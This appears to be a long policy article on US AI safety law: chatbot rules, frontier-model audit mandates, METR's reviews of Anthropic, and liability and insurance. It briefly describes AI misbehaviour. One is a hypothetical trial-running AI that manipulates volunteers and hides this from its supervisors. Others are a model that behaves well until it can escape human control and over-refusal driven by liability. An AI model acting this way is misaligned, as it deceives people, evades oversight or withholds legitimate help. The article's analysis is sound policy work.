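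Bankruptcy doesn't take the product off the market either. Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), and the app will continue under its new owner. A buyer in this kind of sale can usually take the assets free of old claims. Dozens of state attorneys general told the court in October that any sale must address child safety and privacy. The assets for sale included users' private conversations. Jones (2026) argued in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* for a pause until the court knew whether the company had collected its data lawfully. The company has since said it will not transfer the accounts or data of under-18s.

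### California's SB 243

California enacted SB 243, its law on companion chatbots, in October 2025, a year after Garcia sued. Since January 2026 companies have had to:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled;
- have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services, and publish it;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
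- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

From July 2027, companies must also file an annual report with the state's Office of Suicide Prevention that includes how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will give officials figures that no single lawsuit could produce.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If a company had no protocol, a family can point to that instead of persuading a jury that a careful company would have had one. But the family still has to show that the violation caused the injury.

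Companies have to publish their protocols, so a missing one is easy to detect, but a bad one is harder to recognise because the law doesn't specify how many dangerous conversations a protocol should catch. If OpenAI's account of the Raine case is right, ChatGPT repeatedly referred Adam to help, and he still died. Those conversations would have been rated a success under a standard that counted referrals. A better standard would test how a chatbot responds over weeks of conversation with a simulated user who is becoming suicidal.

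Another weakness of the rules for minors is that they apply only when the company knows a user's age, so a company that never asks has fewer duties than one that checks. Legislators in Michigan and Florida have also proposed a right to sue for minors harmed by companion chatbots, and a US Senate bill, the AI-LEAD Act, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers.

Each of these measures still relies heavily on lawsuits filed after the harm. SB 243 doesn't require an outside audit, so no independent tester has to check whether a company's protocol works before a child depends on it.

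## Outside audits of frontier models: the laws of 2026

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits concern catastrophes such as biological attacks, so they would not cover a chatbot that encouraged one teenager to commit suicide. California passed two laws about auditors in September (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Virginia ordered a study of whether to license auditors. Six companies have promised the White House to hire auditors by 31 December.

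| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No, but six companies have promised to |
| Who pays the auditor? | The developer | The client | The company that hires the auditor |
| What may the auditor see? | All materials reasonably necessary | Whatever the client agrees to | Not specified |
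| Against which criteria? | The act's duties, including the developer's own safety framework | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | The company's own controls |
| Who reads the result? | The public, with redactions | The client | A committee of the company's board |
| What follows a bad finding? | A fine, if the company broke certain duties | Nothing under these two laws | The board committee should make sure the company fixes the problem |

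### Illinois: a yearly audit of the company's own promises

SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The bill, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies its audit requirement to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, these developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, much as California's SB 53 already requires.

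A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The act counts only three ways of causing such harm:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
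- escaping the control of its developer or user.

The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under the act, including the duty to follow its own framework. The act sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Suppose one developer promises to spend 200 hours testing whether each model can help with biological weapons, and another promises 20. If the first spends only 150 hours, its auditor must report a deviation. The second passes if it spends its 20 hours. A developer that wants clean audits therefore has a reason to promise less.

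Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist for frontier models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment an open technical and policy challenge, partly because it is hard to build tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know. The only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that the federal standards institute NIST released in 2023, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois bill.

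The developer pays the auditor but may not make the fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The act mentions "materials" but not access to the models, so an auditor who wanted to run new tests might have to argue that the tests were necessary.

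The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls in detail and explain the methods used. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The act gives them no clear right to demand the unredacted report, although the developer must keep it for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward.

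The attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, makes misleading statements about its risks or breaks its own framework, but a bad audit report carries no penalty in itself. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. If a promised set of safety tests costs $4 million, skipping the tests is cheaper than running them, even if the auditor is certain to notice. Any real deterrent would have to come from bad publicity and lawsuits. The act gives injured people no new right to sue, but it doesn't change their existing rights, and a published report of a broken safety promise could help them prove negligence.

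Illinois will also treat a developer as compliant if it follows a federal law that requires comparable audits and that the state has designated as equivalent. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act with its limits on new state audit duties, and those limits cover the Illinois law, the state's audit duty might end before the first audit in 2028.

### California: rules for auditors without a duty to hire them

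California's SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop, by January 2028, a way of recognising expert auditors, which the law calls independent verification organisations. Applicants must show their qualifications and propose the tests and measurements they would use. The agency must also convene working groups that include both engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts. No developer has to hire such an organisation, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes it as a voluntary and flexible framework.

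A recognised auditor may take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates and regardless of the result. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes in its funding, but not on its findings at particular companies. The agency must set up a procedure for withdrawing recognition from auditors that have conflicts of interest, misrepresent facts or fail to follow appropriate standards.

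AB 1405 is stricter about who may do the work. From January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct an audit of a company's AI controls for compliance with California law without being on a public register. This covers every kind of AI system, not just frontier models. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor may not:

- have a relationship with the client that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence;
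- evaluate a system or control that it helped to design or run;
- assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for the client in the past 12 months.

Individual auditors can't negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from working for the client for a year afterwards. Without that rule, an auditor who hopes to join a well-paying AI company after auditing it has a reason to be lenient. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

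The auditor gives its report to the client and has to keep it for at least ten years, but neither law requires anyone to publish it. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency can then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. California's proposed Assure Act has not become law.

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" (MLex, 2026). California may be wise to regulate auditors before requiring audits. New York City required bias audits first, and their quality and independence turned out to be doubtful. But until a law requires audits, the developers with the most to hide can choose not to have one.

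### Virginia's study and the White House Accord

Virginia's HB 797 began as a plan for the state's technology agency to license verification organisations, according to VPAP (2026). The industry group Chamber of Progress opposed the plan, calling it a "broad, mandatory" scheme without clear evidence that it would make the public safer. The law that passed only orders a study, so it sets no rules yet on payment, access or publication. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026) gave a legislative commission until 1 November 2026 to report on whether a framework for verification organisations was feasible. The commission had to consider whether anyone can measure AI risk well enough, what standards already exist and what the scheme would cost. If it favoured a framework, it also had to examine whether a state agency could run a licensing scheme.

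President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company sets up controls to monitor its models, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

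The accord set no dates. In December the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

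The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They have no deadline for finishing the audits, and none of the four layers requires them to publish the results. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty, and a company that ignored its auditor would face no penalty under it.

Oddly, each company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards to audit. An early start could be useful if the auditor points out gaps in the draft standards. But an auditor that helps write the standards may later have to judge its own work, which California will forbid for audits of compliance with state law. One advantage of the accord over the state laws is that it could produce audits of frontier developers a year before Illinois requires any.

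### What METR found at Anthropic

Two reviews of Anthropic show how much an outsider can learn. In an August 2026 report on the risks from its models, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR, an independent evaluator, examined that claim in October in *Review of the ‘Misalignment in high-stakes settings’ section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

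METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But it thought so mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

An auditor checking only whether Anthropic had followed its framework could easily have missed this, because Anthropic had assessed the risk and published a conclusion. METR asked whether the evidence supported that conclusion. This kind of audit is more useful to anyone who might be harmed, but it needs far more expertise and judgment.

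In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic had given it internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review that month, METR said the August risk report had understated the acceleration.

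The November estimate weakens the reassurance from October. If the risk is low mainly because the models aren't yet capable enough, it may not stay low for long when they are improving twice as fast. A yearly audit would have to cover what used to be two years of progress, and much of its evidence would concern models the company had already replaced.

The public versions left out some of the most important evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative about the acceleration, saying it could help other developers speed up too. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions also keep the public from checking how fast Anthropic is moving. In the October review, examples withheld from the public led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR could at least warn readers of this because it had seen both versions.

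Anthropic has proposed making such reviews compulsory. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, quotes the proposal. Evaluators would get the unredacted risk report, access to the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. They would publish their own reviews, including their opinion of any redactions, and could criticise the developer's conduct as long as they didn't reveal confidential details. The Illinois law gives auditors weaker powers. It doesn't expressly give them access to the models or require their opinion of the redactions, and the developer, rather than the auditor, publishes the report.

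METR did this work with Anthropic's cooperation. A company that invites outside reviewers is probably more confident in its safety work than one that doesn't, so the reviews may not reflect conditions at other developers.

### Why a paid auditor may go easy on its client

Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. An unfavourable report would add 40 percentage points to the chance that the developer hires someone else, so it would cost the auditor $4 million on average. A lenient report would add a 1% chance that a court later orders the auditor to pay $100 million for missing a danger, which would cost it $1 million on average, so the auditor would be $3 million better off being lenient.

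Illinois and California both ban fees that depend on the result, but this doesn't change the calculation, because the developer can still choose a friendlier auditor next year. The Transparency Coalition points out that a damaged reputation can also destroy an auditor, as it did the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. But Andersen approved those accounts even though it had a very good reputation to lose, so the risk of losing one is a limited safeguard.

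Access can matter more than money. Ramakrishnan is concerned that expert witnesses need developers' permission to test leading models, and the same concern applies to auditors. An evaluator that loses access to the next model can't do its work, however much funding it has. METR criticised Anthropic despite depending on it for access, so dependence does not always silence an evaluator, but a safety system shouldn't rely on every evaluator being willing to risk its access.

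Lawmakers can encourage honest audits by reducing what auditors lose by being honest or increasing what they lose by being lenient. A trial in India tested the first approach, and lawsuits over breast implants in Europe have tested the second.

### The Gujarat trial

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the regulator on a two-year randomised trial of a different system at 473 factories. About half kept the old arrangement. For the others:

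1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. Independent engineers returned to some of the factories to repeat the measurements.
4. In the second year, the auditors earned more if their figures matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Their readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

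The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest drop compared with the differences between factories. Most of it came from the worst polluters. This is unusually strong evidence that an auditor's incentives affect the harm itself and not just the paperwork. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the trial can't show how much central payment, random assignment or repeat measurements would achieve alone.

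Auditing frontier AI differs from auditing factory smoke in two ways. An engineer can measure particulates again with the same instrument and compare the result with a legal limit, but there is no agreed instrument for measuring misalignment, so two competent, honest evaluators could disagree. Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and many auditors, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers and few groups able to assess them. If only three auditors were qualified, random assignment would still prevent a developer from choosing the most lenient one, but it might select one that knows little about that developer's systems.

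Central payment would be easier to copy. Illinois already has to charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of administering its act. Legislators could raise the fee and have the state choose the auditors and pay them from it. Repeat checks are also feasible for the parts of an audit that have clear answers. A second evaluator could rerun a tenth of the tests, or check whether the company's monitoring had flagged the incidents that the first auditor counted.

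### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. To save money, it filled many of them with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. EU law required PIP to have an outside assessor, called a notified body. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, filled that role and inspected PIP's quality system for more than a decade without discovering the fraud. French inspectors discovered it in 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing. A court later convicted PIP's founder of fraud.

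PIP was insolvent, so many women sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. One was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed and claimed €40,000. She argued that if TÜV Rheinland had checked delivery notes and invoices, it would have found that PIP wasn't using the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland had relied on announced visits, and PIP hid the evidence before the inspectors came.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the implants or examine the company's business records. The body had to investigate further only if there was evidence that the implants might not meet the requirements. The court left it to national law to decide whether patients could claim compensation from a careless notified body. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim. French courts reached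 conflicting decisions. Then in 2021, more than ten years after the fraud came to light, the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

The case shows a weakness in relying on liability to keep auditors honest. A court first has to decide what a careful auditor would have done, and if the rules require little, an auditor who does little isn't careless. EU law now requires notified bodies for medical devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The Illinois act requires no unannounced checks, and a developer that can insist that auditors read material under supervision in its own office will usually know what they have seen.

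Many AI auditors would also be too small to pay a large judgment. If the auditor in the earlier example has only $10 million in assets, a 1% chance of a $100 million judgment costs it $100,000 on average instead of $1 million. TÜV Rheinland was worth suing only because it was large. Compulsory insurance would help by covering damages that small auditors couldn't pay, but it could also drive small nonprofit evaluators out of the market if insurers couldn't estimate the risk.

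### Private regulators with a state licence

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that private bodies do more than check compliance. Governments would set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum level of some risk, and license private regulators that can show how to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would write the detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete to find better or cheaper methods. The government would supervise the regulators and could revoke their licences.

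Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, instead proposes rewarding developers that volunteer for audits. Under *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a developer could seek certification from a licensed private body, which would audit it regularly. In return, the developer would get a safe harbour from tort liability when customers misuse its models. The protection would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, and the private body could withdraw it from a developer that broke the rules.

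The best argument for this model is that private regulators can hire experts more easily than governments can. They can pay engineers what AI companies pay, and they can revise their tests with each new generation of models without waiting for a legislature or a standards committee. If one regulator finds that a $1 million test detects the same dangers as a $5 million test, it can attract clients with the cheaper test without making anyone less safe. Under Ball's version, developers would also know in advance what they must do to avoid liability for misuse. Courts can't offer that certainty until they have decided more cases, and the federal government's unpublished framework for new models doesn't offer it either.

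Ball's safe harbour would leave some victims worse off. In the earlier example of a criminal who uses a model to write a computer worm, the firm could not recover its loss from a certified developer even if it proved ordinary carelessness. California considered a weaker protection for developers in 2025. The original SB 813, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but the firm could still have won by proving otherwise. The legislature later removed the presumption. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

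### Would private regulators race to the bottom?

Companies that can choose their regulator have a reason to pick the most lenient one. If three licensed bodies require two months of testing before release and a fourth requires two weeks, a developer in a hurry will go to the fourth, and the others will lose clients unless they relax their rules. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before the financial crisis of 2008, when the banks that sold mortgage securities also paid for the ratings. A safe harbour increases the danger, because the lenient body would also be selling protection from lawsuits.

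Supporters reply that the state can revoke the licence of a regulator that lowers its standards. Its certificates would then be worthless, so it has a strong reason to remain strict. This works only if the state can recognise a lax regulator before a disaster. Suppose a careful regulator keeps each client's chance of causing a catastrophe at 0.1% a year, while a lax one lets it rise to 1%. With five clients each, the careful one can expect a catastrophe about every 200 years and the lax one about every 20, so in most years their records will look the same.

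The state would therefore have to examine the regulators' work directly, for example by repeating some of their tests as the engineers in Gujarat did. That takes expertise, though far less than regulating every developer. Revocation might also be too drastic to use. If one body certifies half of the leading developers, closing it would strip them all of their safe harbour, including those that had done nothing wrong. Smaller penalties, such as fines or a temporary ban on new clients, would be more credible.

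Nobody has yet shown that a state can supervise AI certifiers this closely, so a full safe harbour would be premature. California's rule on evidence is a better starting point because a careful developer can still benefit from a good audit. The opposing party can ask who chose the auditor and what the auditor was not allowed to see. From 2029, registered auditors will have to record any material gaps in their access, which should make it easier to establish what they could not see.

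## Liability and insurance for catastrophic harm: from SB 1047 to the Hugging Face lawsuit

Two years before California passed its laws on auditors, it nearly made liability a main part of its policy on frontier models. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. If a violation had hurt someone, the attorney general could have sued for damages, punitive damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size rather than by the risks of their uses, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

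A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that the act caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The cap applies only to breaches of the act, so victims can still bring ordinary tort claims. Wiener described SB 1047 as more focused on liability and SB 53 as more focused on transparency.

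### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developers of frontier AI should pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care, as the law already requires of people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger.

He thinks negligence law is too narrow. If a driver runs someone over, a court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether a developer ran the usual safety tests, but not whether it should have released a model that nobody fully understood. If the usual tests aren't good enough, a developer that ran them all would still owe nothing. Strict liability would give it a reason to invent better tests or delay the release.

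Anthropic took a different position in a 2024 letter to California lawmakers about SB 1047. It wanted developers to share liability after an actual catastrophe if their safety protocols fell short of best practices and this contributed to the harm. Weil replies that best practices may be inadequate in a field that hasn't solved its main technical problems. He accepts Anthropic's point that regulators are badly placed to write detailed rules, but concludes that the cost of the risks should fall on developers because they understand those risks best.

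Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates negligence law, which can treat the decision to release something as careless in itself. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also doubts that a jury would sympathise with a developer that released a dangerous model and then argued that nobody could have made it safer. He found no case in which an AI developer had tried this defence. OpenAI, for example, answered the Raines by saying it had tested its model thoroughly.

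Weil's worry remains despite that answer. A jury can compare one company's tests with another's, but it would find it much harder to weigh a general-purpose model's benefits to millions of people against a small chance of disaster.

### Making near misses pay for catastrophes

Strict liability alone can't deter the worst harms, as Weil acknowledges. Any developer whose system killed a million people would be judgment-proof, because the damages would exceed its assets and any plausible insurance coverage, and nobody would be left to sue if a system caused human extinction.

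Weil's solution is to award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. In his example, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part without telling its supervisors. Some of them suffer severe side effects and sue. A court can compensate them for their injuries, but the case also shows that the company's system would deceive people to reach its goal. A more capable system with the same tendency might do far more damage. Weil would make the company pay punitive damages for that risk as well.

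The extra charge depends on how often such incidents happen compared with catastrophes. If one catastrophe costing C is expected for every N smaller incidents of the same kind, then

payment per incident = damage in that incident + C / N

If there is one $100 billion catastrophe for every 1,000 incidents, the extra charge is $100 million per incident. A developer whose system did $2 million of damage would pay $102 million. Over 1,000 incidents, the extra charges would add up to the cost of the catastrophe, and the developer would pay them while it still had money.

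The charge can change what a developer does. Suppose a developer expects one such incident a year and could halve the risk of both incidents and catastrophes for $20 million. The precaution would save it only $1 million a year under ordinary damages but $51 million with the extra charge, so the developer would pay for it.

The method fails if there are too few warning incidents. With only ten per catastrophe, the charge for each would have to be $10 billion, which few developers could pay. Weil says punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 warnings per catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten. He would consider requiring approval before release, as for new medicines, if there were strong reasons to expect few warnings.

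Nobody knows the true ratio for AI, because no such catastrophe has happened. If experts told a court that N could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000, the charge in the example could range from $1 billion down to $10 million. Developers might also reduce the number of warnings without reducing the danger. Weil notes that a system more aware of its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. If training removed half the visible incidents but none of the underlying risk, and courts kept charging $100 million per incident, developers would pay only $50 billion for each expected $100 billion catastrophe.

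American law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court has said punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and a $100 million charge on $2 million of damage is 50 times as much. The court has sometimes considered the harm that could have happened, which helps Weil's case, but a legislature would probably have to create a separate charge. California also doesn't allow companies to insure against punitive damages, which makes the threat harder to pass on to an insurer but means a small developer could pay only what it owns.

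### Strict liability and useful answers

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a million people ask a model for code that helps them test their computers' security. The code is worth $5 million to them and the people whose data they protect, but the developer earns only $500,000. One user misuses the code and does $2 million of damage.

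Society is $3 million better off if the model answers, but under strict liability the developer loses $1.5 million, so it will train the model to refuse. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing if the court agrees that answering was reasonable. Ramakrishnan fears that strict liability would make models refuse too often in many fields, including medicine. He points to vaccines, where the cost of lawsuits probably drove some useful products off the market until Congress intervened.

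Weil thinks that if the benefits of faster AI development outweigh the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for both through higher prices. That works when customers receive most of the benefit. Where other people benefit too, Weil has proposed grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that general subsidies wouldn't change how a model answers particular questions. The developer in the example could keep a $10 million grant and still save $1.5 million by refusing to answer. Only a payment tied to useful answers would help, and a government would struggle to decide what each kind of answer is worth.

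The objection is persuasive for ordinary uses, where a general-purpose model can help with thousands of tasks its developer never considered. It is weaker for a few extreme abilities, such as designing a new pathogen without human help. A legislature could apply strict liability only to those. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could separate them from other abilities. A model that can attack a power grid on its own is clearly dangerous, but he asks how a court should treat one that finds weaknesses in complicated software, or only in simple software. Deciding how dangerous each ability is would involve the same judgments as negligence law.

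Commentators also disagree about whether frontier AI meets the legal test for abnormally dangerous activities. The most recent version of the test requires that the activity pose a highly significant risk even when people take reasonable care, and that it not be in common use. Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models is clearly uncommon because it takes enormous computing power, so the dispute should be about the size of the risk. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to spread to many developers, which would make the activity harder to call uncommon. A court might then also have less reason to hold one developer strictly liable, since attackers could get the same help elsewhere and defenders would need powerful models too.

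### Why a developer close to bankruptcy may gamble

Strict liability may also fail to deter a company that can't pay for a catastrophe. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion with one release and $5 trillion with the other, which is more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would cost the developer everything it owns and no more, so it chooses the more profitable release despite the greater potential harm.

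Under negligence, the safer release might help the developer persuade a jury that it was careful. If the developer has $900 billion and the safer release raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points, that release saves it $1.8 billion on average. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence strengthens the position of a company's lawyers, who can tell executives that better testing might save the company in court. They can't make that argument under strict liability.

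His second example shows that negligence also has limits. A developer with $5 billion in assets faces a possible $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes. The table adds the cost of each programme to what the developer expects to lose in court, assuming that courts make no mistakes.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to society | Developer's total cost under strict liability | Developer's total cost under negligence, if courts require the advanced programme |
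|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic programme, and under negligence the advanced one, which supports Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence. But society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, which prevents $800 million more expected harm than the advanced one for an extra $150 million. If courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to be safe from liability, so it would do better to spend $10 million on the basic programme and accept a 1% chance of losing its $5 billion. On Ramakrishnan's figures,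 negligence therefore gives the developer too little incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, although he calls the incentive significant.

Weil's near-miss damages could help here because they don't depend on the developer surviving a catastrophe. If there were 1,000 near misses for every $200 billion catastrophe, the developer would owe $200 million for each near miss. It could pay 25 times before running out of money, and would have a strong reason to improve its safety well before then. But if near misses are rare, only making the comprehensive programme compulsory would be enough.

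### Why liability can discourage safety research

Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability, but he calls relying only on lawsuits after the harm "in certain respects perverse" because it discourages companies from investigating their own products. A developer can use internal tests to show a jury that it was careful, but a victim can also use them to help prove that the model caused the harm, or that the developer knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages.

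Strict liability doesn't solve this and may make it worse. Because a victim no longer has to prove carelessness, evidence that the model caused the harm exposes the developer to even more liability. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company deciding whether to let anyone download its model. If criminals use a downloaded copy for a cyberattack, victims may never find out which model it was, whereas the company could have a log if the criminals had to use its servers. Allowing downloads is therefore less likely to lead to a successful lawsuit, even though it is riskier. Under negligence, the company at least has to consider that a jury might call the riskier release careless, but strict liability removes that reason to hesitate.

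Makers of chemicals, cars and many consumer products have similar incentives, but regulators can require them to test their products or report dangers. Ramakrishnan wants a government body or neutral experts to check that AI developers investigate their risks properly. Mandatory audits would do this, provided the auditor could examine dangers the developer chose not to look into.

### What Weil thinks liability can't do

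Weil disagrees with Ramakrishnan about the best liability rule, but he also sees limits to liability. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) explains that liability can't make companies fund enough safety research. If one developer spends $50 million on a method that makes every company's models safer, its own liability falls, but its competitors get the method free. He suggests supporting such research through prizes, subsidies and charitable funding.

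Liability also works badly when no particular person can show an injury, as with misinformation during an election, or when the chain of causes is too long. For example, if a developer publishes model details that help competitors catch up, the leading company might respond by rushing out an unsafe product. Someone injured by that product could sue its maker, but not the developer that published the details.

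Companies might also move to countries with weaker rules. They would still be liable for injuries in countries with strict rules, but courts in those countries can't easily collect from a company with no assets there. Weil proposes treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. For governments that build or use AI themselves, he considers liability a weak tool, since the law often protects them from lawsuits and officials respond more to political pressure than to financial loss.

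Weil still thinks these limits are no reason to block liability. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) responds to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who supported a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation. Frazier argued that different liability rules in each state would hold back innovation and disadvantage small developers. Weil warned that the ban could leave a "regulatory vacuum". A single federal liability rule could address Frazier's concern without removing victims' protection.

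### What cyber insurance suggests about AI

Companies that face larger lawsuits buy more insurance, so insurers would help decide which precautions AI companies take. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would do this well, based on the record of cyber insurance, which covers losses from computer attacks and data breaches. They think it did little to reduce policyholders' risks in more than two decades.

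One reason was a shortage of data. American states required companies to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, and companies kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Insurers built up their own records, but attackers changed their methods. An unexpected wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020, in which criminals locked companies' files and demanded payment, led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums.

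Insurers also couldn't tell which customers were careful. They relied on long questionnaires, which missed important details such as how a company had set up its encryption. Customers might have gone to a competitor if insurers had inspected them more thoroughly. Most insurers therefore set prices by a company's revenue or industry, so a company that spent more on security often saved nothing on premiums. Insurers also didn't know which precautions worked best, partly because the lawyers they hired to manage investigations sometimes kept useful findings out of the record so that plaintiffs couldn't obtain them.

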